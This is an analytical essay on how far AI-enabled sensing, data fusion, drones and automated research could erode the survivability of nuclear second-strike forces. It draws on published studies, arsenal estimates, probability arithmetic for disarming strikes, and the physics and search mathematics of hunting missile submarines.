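# AI and the survival of nuclear forces: how serious the threat is and which investments reduce it

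## How nuclear forces survive an attack, and where AI comes in

Nuclear deterrence means dissuading an adversary from attacking by threatening nuclear retaliation. The threat works only if the adversary expects it to be carried out. An arsenal that an enemy could destroy before it was used would deter very little, and in a crisis it might even invite attack. Deterrence therefore depends more on how many weapons a state could still use after an enemy strike than on how many it owns.

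A second strike is nuclear retaliation launched after absorbing a nuclear attack. A nuclear force is survivable if enough of it, and the means to command it, would outlast an attack and be able to retaliate. A disarming strike is a first strike meant to destroy so much of a rival's nuclear force that its retaliation would be tolerable or impossible. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) takes its test of stability from the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote in 1960 that the balance holds only if neither power could wipe out the other's capacity to hit back. A balance in which only one side could disarm the other fails this test, even if the stronger side has no intention of doing so, because the weaker side has to plan for the possibility.

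A secure second strike also limits how far a richer country with stronger conventional forces can pressure its rival. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed this on the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026. The American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, and American conventional forces are far superior. But the United States can press Russia only so far on matters the Russian leadership cares about, because Russia can always raise the risk of nuclear escalation. If Russia lost its second strike, that limit would disappear.

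### How a force outlasts an attack

A counterforce attack targets an opponent's weapons and command system rather than its cities. The oldest protection against it is hardening. A silo, for example, is a reinforced underground tube that holds a missile. Anyone with satellite photographs can locate it, but destroying it takes a nearly direct hit.

Concealment, by contrast, protects weapons that are usually fragile once an enemy finds them. A missile submarine (SSBN) is nuclear-powered, carries long-range nuclear missiles and can stay submerged for months. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so searchers rely mainly on sound, and modern submarines make very little of it. A single surviving submarine can do enormous damage: Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces*, the annual survey of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, that an American one has room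 for 20 missiles with an average of four or five warheads each, or 80 to 100 in all. The equivalent on land is the mobile launcher (TEL), a large vehicle that carries, raises and fires a nuclear missile. It moves between hiding places such as tunnels and bridges, or sits under netting. Russia and China rely on such vehicles. The United States has none because, according to Winter-Levy, the public would not tolerate nuclear missiles on its roads.

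Bombers are the most vulnerable nuclear forces while they are on the ground. They survive by dispersing or by taking off before the missiles arrive, and unlike missiles they can turn back. An attacker can also hit them without missiles or nuclear weapons. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service launched drones from civilian trucks parked near five Russian air bases, one of them 2,700 miles from the Ukrainian border, and reportedly hit nuclear-capable bombers. *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025) treats the attack as proof that swarms of cheap devices can reach important nuclear assets.

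Redundancy protects against the failure of any of these. A state that keeps many weapons of several types can lose one type to an unforeseen discovery and still retaliate with the others.

Another way to keep missiles from being destroyed is launch on warning, which means firing them when sensors report an incoming attack, before any enemy missile lands. This is not strictly a second strike, but an attacker still has to reckon with it. The danger is that sensors can be wrong, and leaders have only minutes to find out. The temptation to adopt launch on warning is strongest with silos because, as Kristensen and Korda point out, a single missile with several independently aimed warheads can destroy the missiles in up to ten of them. For this reason, Russia and the United States have kept missiles on high alert for decades, and China appears to be following. The US Defense Department says China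 has at least three early-warning satellites, which can reportedly detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre within three or four minutes.

None of these protections is permanent, and critics were questioning two of them well before the present AI boom. Using geospatial analysis and unclassified models, the political scientists Lieber and Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that accuracy had undercut hardening and that remote sensing was undercutting concealment, while post-Cold War cuts had reduced redundancy. A companion policy brief, the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, estimates that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance by 2017. If an attacker aimed one warhead at each of 200 silos, about 182 would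 survive at the 1985 odds and about 20 at the 2017 odds. A second warhead for each silo would reduce the expected number of survivors at the 2017 odds to two, provided that misses were independent of one another and that no missile had been launched on warning. Those are large assumptions, but it is hard to dispute that silos have become more vulnerable.

Lieber and Press were more cautious about concealment. In the brief, they conceded that finding mobile forces "remains a major challenge", but argued that radar satellites, drones, unattended ground sensors and fast data links have made hiding harder than it was in 1991, when the American-led coalition struggled to find Iraq's mobile missiles. They concluded that the United States should improve its counterforce weapons and avoid cutting its arsenal. *New Era or New Error* (Snyder, Pelopidas and colleagues, 2018) continued the argument in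 the same journal.

### Who depends on what

Kristensen and Korda estimate that the nine nuclear-armed states had about 9,745 usable warheads in January 2026. About 4,012 of these were on missiles or at bases with operational forces, and 2,100 to 2,200 were on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. The table gives their figures by state. For the United States and Russia, the launcher and aircraft columns cover only long-range forces.

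| State | Usable warheads | Deployed | Land-based missile launchers | Missile submarines | Nuclear-role aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 | 324, silo and mobile | 13 | 60 |
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 | 400, all silo | 14 | 65 |
| China | 620 | about 34 | 775, silo and mobile | 6 | 20 |
| France | 290 | 280 | none | 4 | 50 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 120 | none | 4 | none |
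| India | 190 | about 12 | 88 | 3 possibly operational | 48 |
| Pakistan | 170 | none | 126 | none | 36 |
| Israel | 90 | none | 50 | none (5 diesel-electric boats may carry cruise missiles) | 50 |
| North Korea | 60 | none | number uncertain | none operational | none listed |

How a country bases its warheads matters more than how many it has. The United States has about 970 warheads on submarines and 400 in silos, so most of its second strike depends on its submarines staying hard to detect. Russia has more warheads on land-based missiles (about 892) than at sea (about 704). It is harder to establish how much of that land force depends on hiding, because 272 of the launchers are for missile types that come in both silo and mobile versions, and Kristensen and Korda do not separate the two.

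China has been adding every kind of protection at once. It has about 320 launchers in new silo fields, and the US Defense Department says more than 100 of them are loaded. It also has about 130 mobile launchers for its longest-range missiles and another 300 for a medium-to-intermediate-range type. Perhaps a third of those 300 have a nuclear role. But most Chinese warheads are stored apart from their missiles. A surprise attack would therefore meet a quite different force from an attack weeks into a crisis, when crews had fitted the warheads and driven the launchers out of their garrisons.

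Countries with smaller arsenals have fewer forces that could survive an attack. Britain always keeps one submarine at sea, carrying about 40 warheads, and in a surprise attack its whole second strike would depend on that boat. France has a similar submarine fleet and some nuclear-capable aircraft. Pakistan has no working sea-based force and stores its warheads separately from their launchers. North Korea has no operational missile submarine. India may occasionally send out one submarine with a dozen warheads.

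All of these are outside estimates, and they are becoming less certain. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia expired in February 2026 without a replacement, ending both the treaty's limits and the official declarations on deployed weapons. Knox (2026) calculates in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* that the two countries could field hundreds of additional weapons within weeks and double their deployed forces within a few years.

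### Three routes to a disarmed rival

Winter-Levy and Lalwani distinguish three ways a state could deprive a rival of its second strike. It could destroy the weapons, which means locating every submarine and mobile launcher as well as every silo. It could disable the sensors, command posts and communications that warn of attack and carry launch orders, known together as the command network (NC3). A submarine that survives but receives no orders may never fire. Or it could intercept the retaliation with missile defences good enough that the rival's threat is no longer credible.

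An attacker could combine these routes. Interceptors able to stop twenty warheads would be almost useless against a full Russian salvo, but they might suffice against a force that had already lost most of its missiles and half its communications. Modest progress on each route could therefore add up to a larger threat than it seems, although each added step also has to work the first time, and the attacker would need to be very sure that the whole plan would succeed. The difficulty of each route also depends on the target country. Destroying Britain's weapons would require finding one submarine on patrol and hitting the others in or near port, while destroying America's would require finding perhaps ten submarines and hitting 400 silos.

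### What "AI" means in this debate

Four different things go under the name, and they have different limits.

The most familiar use of AI is pattern recognition in sensor data. Software trained on examples detects targets, or traces of them, in satellite images, sound recordings or radio signals. Horowitz and colleagues thought in 2019 that such methods could in principle help a state locate and track mobile missiles and submarines, but cautioned that a disarming strike needs the locations in real time. A better program misses fewer launchers for the same number of false alarms (detections where there is no target). It cannot find what no sensor recorded, but many things now act as sensors. Shaw and colleagues, who interviewed 32 specialists, stress the data trails of phones and networks, from which software can reconstruct the routines of the people who guard and operate nuclear weapons.

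Sensor fusion combines data from several kinds of sensor to find or follow a target that no single one could. Winter-Levy's example is a system that compares faint sonar contacts with readings from magnetic detectors, which respond to a submarine's steel hull, and with satellite radar images that might show its wake. Three weak signals in the same place may together amount to a detection, but they are much weaker evidence if the same storm produced all three.

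Autonomous underwater drones could search for submarines or trail them out of port, and autonomous aerial drones could hunt for missile launchers, without a human pilot for each. They put more sensors, and sometimes weapons, in more places. Militaries would still have to build and power large numbers of them, and communicating with drones under water is difficult.

Lastly, AI could speed up weapons research, which would affect everything else. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, expects that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and manufacturing military hardware by an order of magnitude. A country might then build a radar satellite constellation or a missile shield that engineers already know how to design but no government has been able to afford. Research automation on this scale is a forecast, whereas pattern recognition, data fusion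 and autonomous vehicles already exist in some form. Its effect on deterrence depends on how far one country gets ahead of the others.

Much of the current diplomacy concerns a separate issue, the use of AI inside a state's own command network. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, worries that AI will rush commanders and that they will trust its confident advice even when it is wrong. This issue bears only partly on survivability, chiefly through launch on warning, where a false alarm could start a nuclear war.

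### Three positions

One school holds that nuclear forces can reliably survive an attack, because finding them is an immense problem, the attacker has to solve all of it at once, and the defender will respond with countermeasures. Winter-Levy and Lalwani share this view, though they state reservations about a very sudden leap in AI. Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026), the newest statement of the view for submarines, argues that the laws of physics leave the seas "far from transparent" for now.

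Lieber and Press hold a second view, that survivability was already declining before AI and that AI worsens the decline. They think the strongest states can still deploy forces that would survive, while weaker states with small arsenals will struggle to do so, and they therefore do not expect deterrence to collapse everywhere.

Pimpale argues for the third, that a large AI lead could end deterrence between the leader and everyone else. On this argument, expense has been a bigger obstacle to a disarming strike than physical impossibility, so a state whose costs fell tenfold could overwhelm a rival whose costs had not fallen.

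These positions conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different countries and periods. One could believe that American submarines are safe through the 2030s, that North Korea's launchers are already vulnerable, and that nobody knows what a decade of automated research would do. The real disagreement is over whether a threatened state would see the danger and be able to pay for a response before its rival could exploit it.

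### The judgement to be made

Defence planners, the legislators who vote their budgets and the analysts who advise both must judge whether AI's threat to a given force is negligible, significant but limited, or enough to end deterrence. The answer may differ between submarines and truck-mounted missiles. They must then decide what to buy. The main options are better hiding, decoys, and ways to mislead an adversary's sensors. Each can help, but may also weaken crisis stability, the condition in which neither side gains by striking first in a crisis, or arms-race stability, the condition in which neither side gains by building more or newer forces in peacetime.

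Nuclear equipment stays in service for so long that putting off decisions until the threat is certain also has consequences. Kristensen and Korda report that the first of America's new Columbia-class missile submarines should begin patrols in 2031 at the earliest. If it serves as long as Britain's present boats, 37 or 38 years, it will still have to hide in the late 2060s. The Minuteman III missiles in American silos will remain until at least 2050.

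Some of the evidence that would settle the matter is secret. Governments do not publish how often their navies find foreign submarines or how their command networks perform in tests, and even an official with full access to one side's files sees only part of the other's. Decisions will therefore rest partly on belief. Complacency could leave a force exposed, and alarm could lead a government to take dangerous risks. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes that governments' beliefs about technological progress, as well as the progress itself, affect the risks they will run in bringing AI into nuclear operations. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, give examples of what a frightened state might do, including giving more people launch authority and building "dead hand" systems that fire automatically unless someone keeps stopping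 them.

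## Setting the standard: how sure an attacker must be

Better sensors and software will probably help states find some of one another's hidden weapons, but an attacker who destroys most of a nuclear force still faces retaliation from the rest. Defence planners can therefore judge the threat better by what it would lead governments to do than by whether some weapons can be found.

On that measure, a threat is negligible if it changes nobody's choices. It is significant but limited if it leads to higher costs, new force postures, arms racing and more dangerous crises, but retaliation stays likely. It ends deterrence if a leader could rationally expect to disarm a rival, based on good evidence rather than an adviser's exaggerated claims about a new system. Each rating applies to one pair of states, one kind of force and one period.

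The middle grade is broad. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, a RAND Corporation paper, Geist and Lohn (2018) argue that AI could make nuclear war winnable only in an extreme case, but that it would undermine stability just by casting doubt on retaliation at some level of conflict.

### The arithmetic of destroying everything

Suppose a country has 20 hidden launchers or submarines, and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one. If success or failure against one target does not change the odds against another, the chance of destroying all 20 is 0.95 to the power of 20, or 36 per cent. At 99 per cent against each target, the chance rises to 82 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance of destroying all 20, the attacker needs about 99.7 per cent against each.

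Reaching 99.7 per cent is hard because the attacker has to detect a hidden target, identify it correctly, track it until a weapon arrives, and have the weapon work. If each of these four steps succeeds 99 per cent of the time, the attacker has a 96 per cent chance of destroying a single target and a 45 per cent chance of destroying all 20. For a 95 per cent chance of destroying all 20, each step would have to succeed about 99.94 per cent of the time.

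The requirement also depends on how many targets there are. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Nuclear Modernization Programs*, eight to ten American missile submarines are on patrol at any time. *Current status*, a page kept by the independent research project Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, lists 198 Russian mobile launchers for long-range missiles. The table applies the same arithmetic to these numbers. The percentages are illustrative because no government publishes its real chances against any type of target.

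| Hidden targets | Chance of destroying all, at 95% each | Chance of destroying all, at 99% each | Needed against each for 95% overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (British submarine on patrol) | 95% | 99% | 95% |
| 10 (American submarines on patrol, upper figure) | 60% | 90% | 99.5% |
| 20 (the example above) | 36% | 82% | 99.7% |
| 198 (Russian mobile launchers, all dispersed) | under 0.01% | 14% | 99.97% |

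The last row applies only after a crisis has sent the launchers out of their garrisons. Before then, only a handful of submarines would be in unknown positions, so Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* considers a surprise strike outside a crisis the most feasible kind. But leaders have the least reason to run such a risk when there is no crisis.

The 95 per cent threshold for the top grade is a convention. A one-in-twenty chance of nuclear retaliation might still deter most leaders, and Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that an attacker would need to be close to 100 per cent certain. An 82 per cent chance of success fits no grade neatly, because retaliation would be unlikely but the risk of it would still be nearly one in five. It belongs at the top of the middle grade, and a government in that position should treat it as urgent.

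### When one discovery exposes every target

The chances of finding different hidden weapons are not fully independent. Submarines of one class share a design, so a method that finds one may find them all. Navies cannot redesign them quickly. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that if AI speeds up research considerably, an adversary may find ways to defeat a long-serving class, such as America's Columbia submarines, faster than the Navy can modify it.

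In the extreme case, where all 20 targets fully share a weakness, a 95 per cent chance against each target means a 95 per cent chance that the method works on all of them and a 5 per cent chance that it works on none. The chance of complete success rises from 36 per cent with independent targets to 95 per cent, although the attacker has not improved against any single target. But failure becomes much worse, because the attacker has a one-in-twenty chance of facing the entire force, whereas with independent targets the chance that five or more survive is only about one in 400.

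A shared countermeasure helps the defender in the same way. If an attacker's method works 99.9 per cent of the time against each of 20 targets, but there is a one-in-ten chance that the defender has secretly found a way to defeat it, the attacker's chance of destroying all 20 is about 88 per cent. More satellites or better software could not raise that chance above 90 per cent unless they also uncovered the countermeasure.

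The best argument for keeping several types of weapon is that an attacker may need a separate breakthrough against each. If an attacker needed separate breakthroughs against submarines, mobile launchers and the command network, and had a 90 per cent chance of achieving each, its chance of achieving all three would be 73 per cent. That figure assumes the three chances are independent, which is doubtful if one general advance in AI could produce all three breakthroughs.

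### Missed launchers and false alarms

Detection software typically gives each object a score, and its operators decide how high the score must be to count as a target. If they set the threshold low, they catch nearly every launcher but also flag many ordinary lorries. Raising it reduces false alarms but misses more launchers. Better software eases this trade-off, which is severe when targets are rare, but does not remove it.

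Suppose 20 launchers are hidden among 19,980 other large vehicles. At a lenient setting, the software flags 99 per cent of the launchers and 1 per cent of the other vehicles. This produces about 20 correct detections and 200 false alarms, so only 9 per cent of the flagged vehicles are launchers. At a stricter setting, the software flags 90 per cent of the launchers and 0.1 per cent of the other vehicles. This produces about 18 correct detections and only 20 false alarms, but the chance of finding all 20 launchers falls from 82 to 12 per cent.

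An attacker could choose the lenient setting and strike everything it flagged, but this would take a very large number of weapons. In the RAND model that Geist and Lohn describe, an attacker needs three to five submarine-launched warheads to be confident of destroying one mobile launcher. Striking 220 suspected launchers would therefore take 660 to 1,100 warheads, and the United States has only about 970 on its submarines.

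A second sensor would help a great deal if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. If it had the same error rates and the attacker counted only vehicles that both sensors flagged, the 200 false alarms would drop to about two. But the attacker would also miss more launchers, and the chance of finding all 20 would fall to 67 per cent. The launchers can also move during the time the second check takes.

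Rarity also makes the software harder to train. *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?* (Loss 2019), written at the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, explains that there are few real images of launchers and many of other vehicles. A program can therefore score well while almost never reporting a launcher. In the example above, one that never reported any would be right 99.9 per cent of the time. Developers can add artificial images of launchers, but then the program may mistake ordinary vehicles for them. Recognition software has improved greatly since 2019, so Loss's account is a poor guide to how accurate it is now, but the arithmetic of rare targets is the same.

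False alarms can also badly mislead an attacker about what an attack achieved. During the 1991 Gulf War, coalition forces carried out about 1,500 air strikes against Iraq's mobile Scud missiles in 43 days, and aircrews reported destroying about 80 launchers. The official survey of the air war, which Loss quotes, could not confirm that they had destroyed any. Most of what they hit seems to have been decoys, or vehicles such as tanker lorries that looked the same to the sensors. Surveillance is far better today, and Loss acknowledges that other specialists consider the episode a poor comparison for modern long-range launchers. American forces prepared much more thoroughly for the 2003 war, but no Scuds appeared, so the improvements went untested.

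### Why nobody can rehearse a disarming strike

Winter-Levy and Lalwani stress that an attacker would have to get everything right the first time. A navy cannot practise sinking every enemy submarine at once. A cyber unit cannot test its software on the enemy's actual command network, because the enemy might mistake the test for the start of a war, so it would have to practise on a model built from incomplete knowledge. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Lalwani imagined telling a president that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. Even a president who believed the claim might not be sure enough to launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons.

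Statistics support this doubt. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a method works at least 99.7 per cent of the time, testers would need about 1,000 trials in a row without a failure, all under conditions resembling the real attack.

The argument is weaker for individual parts of the plan. Satellite operators could follow launchers through thousands of ordinary movements and check their predictions against later images. A navy could trail a foreign submarine and learn whether it kept contact. Such tests would give a state real evidence of how well it can find launchers and submarines in peacetime. It would learn much less about the decoys, jamming and hiding places its rival was saving for a war, or about whether dozens of attacks would arrive on time. Loss adds that even perfect results in simulated hunts would not guarantee success on unfamiliar data.

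A careful leader would therefore have good reason to hesitate, but not every leader is careful. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes "hype periods" early in the life of a technology, when people think it works better than it does. They may then trust a machine so much that they stop looking for its errors, which is called automation bias. Loss suspects that impressive results on narrow tasks lead officials to credit software with human-like understanding. In a "trust gap", by contrast, a system works better than people believe. Their doubt might restrain an attacker who could succeed, but a defender could not count on that restraint to last.

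The historical record is somewhat reassuring. Winter-Levy notes that the United States did not use its early nuclear monopoly to attack the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders did not want to be the aggressor in another war. According to Loss, no state has ever attacked another's operational nuclear arsenal. But no state has had strong grounds to expect complete success against a large modern force, so we cannot tell from the record what a leader with such grounds would do.

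### Leaders who would accept some losses

The 36 per cent figure assumes that the attacker must destroy all 20 targets. An attacker who could tolerate one survivor would have a 74 per cent chance of success with the same 95 per cent chance of destroying each target. For a 95 per cent chance of success, that attacker would need about a 98.2 per cent chance of destroying each target, rather than the 99.7 per cent needed to destroy all 20.

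Specialists disagree about whether such tolerance makes sense. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think that destroying 90 per cent of a large arsenal would achieve little, because the remaining 10 per cent could still devastate the attacker. American policy has long favoured damage limitation, the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20 and that the ability to reduce the toll is worth having. Pimpale suggests that authoritarian governments and countries already at war might be more willing to lose a city or two, and that missile defences would let an attacker leave more weapons intact. How much damage is unacceptable is a political judgement, and a defender can only guess what its rival would decide.

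How sure an attacker must be depends partly on what a surviving weapon carries, and some widely quoted figures for submarines are too high. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that one submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, and Pimpale gives "hundreds". Kristensen and Korda estimate only 80 to 100 for an American boat, and other counts support that range. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation puts the average at 90. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) gives a total of roughly 970 submarine warheads. Dividing that by the Arms Control Association's count of 220 deployed missiles gives 4.4 warheads per missile, or 88 per boat at 20 missiles each.

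The figure of 200 may come from the submarines' original design. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* says that each boat had 24 missiles before the New START treaty reduced the number to 20. At the maximum of eight warheads per missile, 24 missiles could carry 192 warheads and 20 can carry 160. Because the treaty has expired, the Navy could load more warheads than it does now.

Russian submarines carry fewer warheads. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces estimates 544 warheads for 13 boats, or about 42 each, while Kristensen and Korda's higher total of about 704 works out at about 54 each. There is no firm figure for China. Kristensen (2026) reports that American officials privately suggest its submarines may carry nuclear-armed missiles on patrol, but stresses the uncertainty. Even with the corrected numbers, the 40 to 90 nuclear warheads on one surviving submarine would be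 a catastrophe for any country. An attacker who tolerates "one survivor" therefore concedes far more if the survivor is a submarine than if it is a truck with a single missile.

A formula can show how certainty, gain and loss trade off. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theory paper mainly about the race to build general AI, calculates the break-even point for a nuclear first strike:

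V = (I + (1 − p) × D) / p

V is the smallest prize that would make the strike worthwhile, p is the chance of disarming the rival, D is the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, and I is the up-front cost. Leaving I aside, a 36 per cent chance of success requires a prize worth about 1.8 times the damage from retaliation. At 82 per cent, the prize needs to be worth only about a fifth of that damage, and at 95 per cent about a nineteenth. The formula cannot predict what leaders would do, because they do not put numbers on the loss of their cities, but it shows how quickly the required prize shrinks as confidence in success rises.

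The formula also assumes that a leader who waits is safe. If the leader instead sees a chance q of an imminent enemy attack that would do the same damage D, the term (1 − p) becomes (1 − p − q). With an 82 per cent chance of disarming the rival and an 18 per cent chance of being attacked, the required prize falls to almost nothing. A leader who fears an attack can therefore be willing to strike with less confidence of success. Loss similarly concludes that leaders who believed an attack was coming might settle for a "good enough" strike to limit the damage.

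### How belief does harm without capability

A state might gain from a disarming capability without ever using it. Geist and Lohn argue that a weaker country may give way before a confrontation begins if it merely fears that its rival could disarm it. They think a threat to do this with conventional weapons would be especially dangerous because it would be more believable than a threat of nuclear attack. Pimpale also considers open coercion, in which the leading state displays its new forces and the other gives in without a war. But the display gives the rival a reason to work on countermeasures. Coercion would be least likely to work when the weaker state's territory or regime was at stake, since that state might risk nuclear war rather than surrender.

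In May and June 2017, RAND held three workshops on what AI might do by 2040, with 16, 19 and 15 participants from the nuclear and AI fields. A central theme was the gap between belief and capability. At the second workshop, a group of mostly nuclear-security experts concluded that AI could allow a state to track and target its rival's retaliatory forces. Another group, which included a prominent specialist in generating realistic fakes, disagreed because it expected machine learning to remain easy to fool, so states could still hide their launchers. At the third workshop, officials and other policy specialists preferred to attack the sensors and communications that such tracking would rely on.

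Geist and Lohn sort the opinions they heard into three camps. "Complacents" thought the tracking problem too hard even for advanced AI. "Alarmists" feared that AI would expose existing forces, or would frighten their owners into acting as if they were exposed. "Subversionists" focused on ways to trick the software. Such tricks could reassure a defender who trusted them, but could also embolden an attacker who expected to fool the other side's warning system. Geist and Lohn conclude that a tracking system "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing", and that one that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that works. Their participants expected the greatest risk just after a new capability appeared, before anyone understood its limits.

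These opinions come from a few dozen people and predate the current generation of AI, and Geist and Lohn suspect that their workshops drew too few Complacents. The claim about belief is stronger because it does not depend on any forecast of what AI will do. Russia is a partial example. Geist and Lohn infer that worry about American threats to its mobile missiles helped push Moscow back towards large missiles in silos, which it would have to fire during an attack to be sure of using them. Russia has paid for a new missile of this kind, the Sarmat, even though no one has shown that the United States could destroy its mobile force. Kristensen and Korda report that the Sarmat is more than eight years late and that far more of its test launches have failed than succeeded.

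In a crisis, the same fear could start a war. If weapons capable of a quick disarming strike appeared near its borders, a state might decide that it had to use its missiles or lose them. The attacker's doubts would not reassure the defender, who could not see them. Software makes the threat harder to judge because a better program for analysing existing data is not visible in the way that satellites and interceptors are. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that rivals might not know that such a breakthrough had happened. For the same reason, a government that had made no breakthrough would struggle to prove it. Lalwani advises governments to be careful how they talk about racing to build a decisive AI weapon, because such talk could intensify nuclear competition.

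## Judging the risk to missile submarines

Satellites can detect a missile submarine in port or on the surface, but they lose it once it dives deep and slows down. To destroy a fleet on patrol, an attacker would have to search the patrol areas, detect a submarine's faint signal amid the noise of the sea, identify the type of vessel, and follow it until the order to attack. The attacker would have to do this for every submarine at about the same time.

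*Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) goes through these steps for the American, Russian and Chinese fleets, using public sources that include many Chinese technical papers. Governments keep secret how noisy their submarines are, where they patrol, and from how far away their navies can hear a rival's submarines, so the numbers in this debate are outsiders' estimates or assumptions.

### Why hunters rely on sound

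Seawater absorbs light and radar waves, but sound can travel through it for many kilometres. A nuclear submarine makes noise with its propeller and the machinery that turns the reactor's heat into motion. Passive sonar picks up that noise with underwater microphones, without revealing the listener. It has become less effective as submarines have become quieter. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, which Stefanick cites as a sign of how hard modern submarines are to hear.

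Chinese navy researchers have estimated how far away American systems could detect a Chinese submarine in the Miyako Strait, a 250-kilometre-wide gap in Japan's southern island chain. Their figures, which Stefanick reproduces, show that a large array of seabed microphones could detect a slow submarine at 5 to 63 kilometres and a fast one at 50 to 90. An array towed behind a ship could detect a slow submarine at only 1 to 6 kilometres. The distances for slow submarines matter more because missile submarines patrol slowly.

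These ranges vary so much because conditions in the sea vary widely. In deep parts of the South China Sea, background noise can differ by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. Near Hainan, a small change in direction can weaken a sound by a further 20 to 30 decibels, or a factor of 100 to 1,000. Such differences can shorten detection ranges more than decades of work on quieter submarines have. Software can learn local conditions, but it cannot recover a sound that is too faint for the microphone to pick up.

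Ocean warming will alter these conditions, because layers of warm and cold water bend sound. Its effect on sonar will probably differ from one sea to another, so neither side can depend on warming for protection. In Russia's Arctic waters, warming can both endanger submarines and help hide them. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *A Crown Jewel in Peril* (2026) links the vulnerability of Russia's nuclear forces there to the melting of sea ice, which long kept the region hostile to military activity. But more ships now cross the Barents Sea, and Stefanick reports that its background noise has recently risen about tenfold per decade, which makes submarines harder to hear.

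A submarine is hard to follow even after it has been heard, because passive sonar gives the direction of a sound but usually not its distance. The hunter has to estimate distance by manoeuvring and comparing directions over time, which works well only if it can stay quiet while moving faster than its target. Finabel (2026), a research body for European armies, also warns that passive sonar cannot reliably distinguish a missile submarine from a non-nuclear one. A hunter might follow the wrong boat for days or, during a conventional war, sink a missile submarine by mistake.

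Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and listens for the echo, so it can find a silent submarine. But a submarine can hear the pulse from much farther away than the sender can detect an echo, so it can locate the hunter and has time to turn away. A navy guarding its own waters has less reason to hide, and can put loud transmitters on the seabed or drop them from aircraft while listening with separate, silent receivers. Active sonar therefore helps a country protect its missile submarines near home more than it helps an enemy hunt them there.

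### Magnetism, lasers and radar

A submarine's steel hull slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field. Existing sensors can detect the distortion about a kilometre away, and some researchers claim that quantum sensors, which use quantum effects to measure fields very precisely, could do so at six kilometres. The distortion weakens with the cube of the distance. *Assessing Quantum Magnetometry as an Emerging Detection Modality for Strategic Anti-Submarine Warfare* (Coy, 2025) points out that a tenfold better sensor would therefore little more than double the range. Going from one kilometre to six would take a sensor 216 times as sensitive, which would also pick up far more natural variation in the field. Magnetic sensors can confirm a contact that sonar has already found, but their range is too short to search an ocean.

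Laser pulses from a satellite could in principle reflect off a submarine near the surface, but clouds block them, and cloud cover over the Taiwan Strait ranges from 50 to nearly 80 per cent. Stefanick calculates that a satellite moving at seven kilometres a second would have to fire about 2,000 pulses a second to hit a submarine often enough to detect it. Anything else ten metres across, such as a whale, would look much the same.

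Radar works through cloud and at night, and can sometimes detect the pattern a submarine's wake makes on the surface. American and Soviet scientists worked extensively on this from the 1970s. More recent Chinese simulations suggest that the chance of detection falls sharply if the submarine is slow or deep, or if the wind is strong. Missile submarines on patrol are both slow and deep. Stefanick found no public evidence that a radar satellite could detect them reliably without producing many false alarms.

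### How long a search takes

Even a hunter with a perfect sensor needs time. If a submarine moves unpredictably and does not know where its hunters are, the chance that they have found it is:

P = 1 − exp(−Wvt/A)

P is the chance of at least one detection, and exp is the exponential function. W is the sweep width, the width of the strip a searcher covers as it moves, which is twice its detection range. The searcher's speed is v, t is the total search time of all the searchers, and A is the area to be searched. Wvt/A is therefore the number of times the searchers have covered the whole area.

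Suppose ten searchers each travel at 10 kilometres an hour with a sweep width of 20 kilometres. Together they sweep 2,000 square kilometres an hour, so they need 500 hours to cover one million square kilometres once. In that time they would find a stationary submarine if their sweeps never overlapped, but a moving one can enter water they have already searched, so their chance of finding it is only 63 per cent. A 95 per cent chance takes about 1,500 hours, or two months. Doubling the detection range would halve that to about 750 hours.

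Stefanick applies this reasoning to an American search for five Russian or Chinese missile submarines in three million square kilometres of sea. Each missile submarine stays in its own fifth of the area, and two American attack submarines, which are built to hunt ships and other submarines, search each fifth. After about 180 days, the searchers have a 95 per cent chance of finding any given missile submarine, but only a 77 per cent chance of finding all five. After 60 days, the chance of finding all five is about 10 per cent.

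The table extends the calculation. Its last row assumes that ten American submarines are spread over 30 million square kilometres of ocean, consistent with Stefanick's description of their patrol areas as tens of millions of square kilometres.

| Search by ten hunters | Time to cover the area once | 95% chance of finding one particular submarine | 95% chance of finding all | The same, with detection range doubled |
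|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 submarine in 1 million sq km | 21 days | 62 days | 62 days | 31 days |
| 5 submarines in 3 million sq km (Stefanick's case) | 63 days | 187 days | 287 days | 143 days |
| 10 submarines in 30 million sq km | 1.7 years | 5.1 years | 9 years | 4.5 years |

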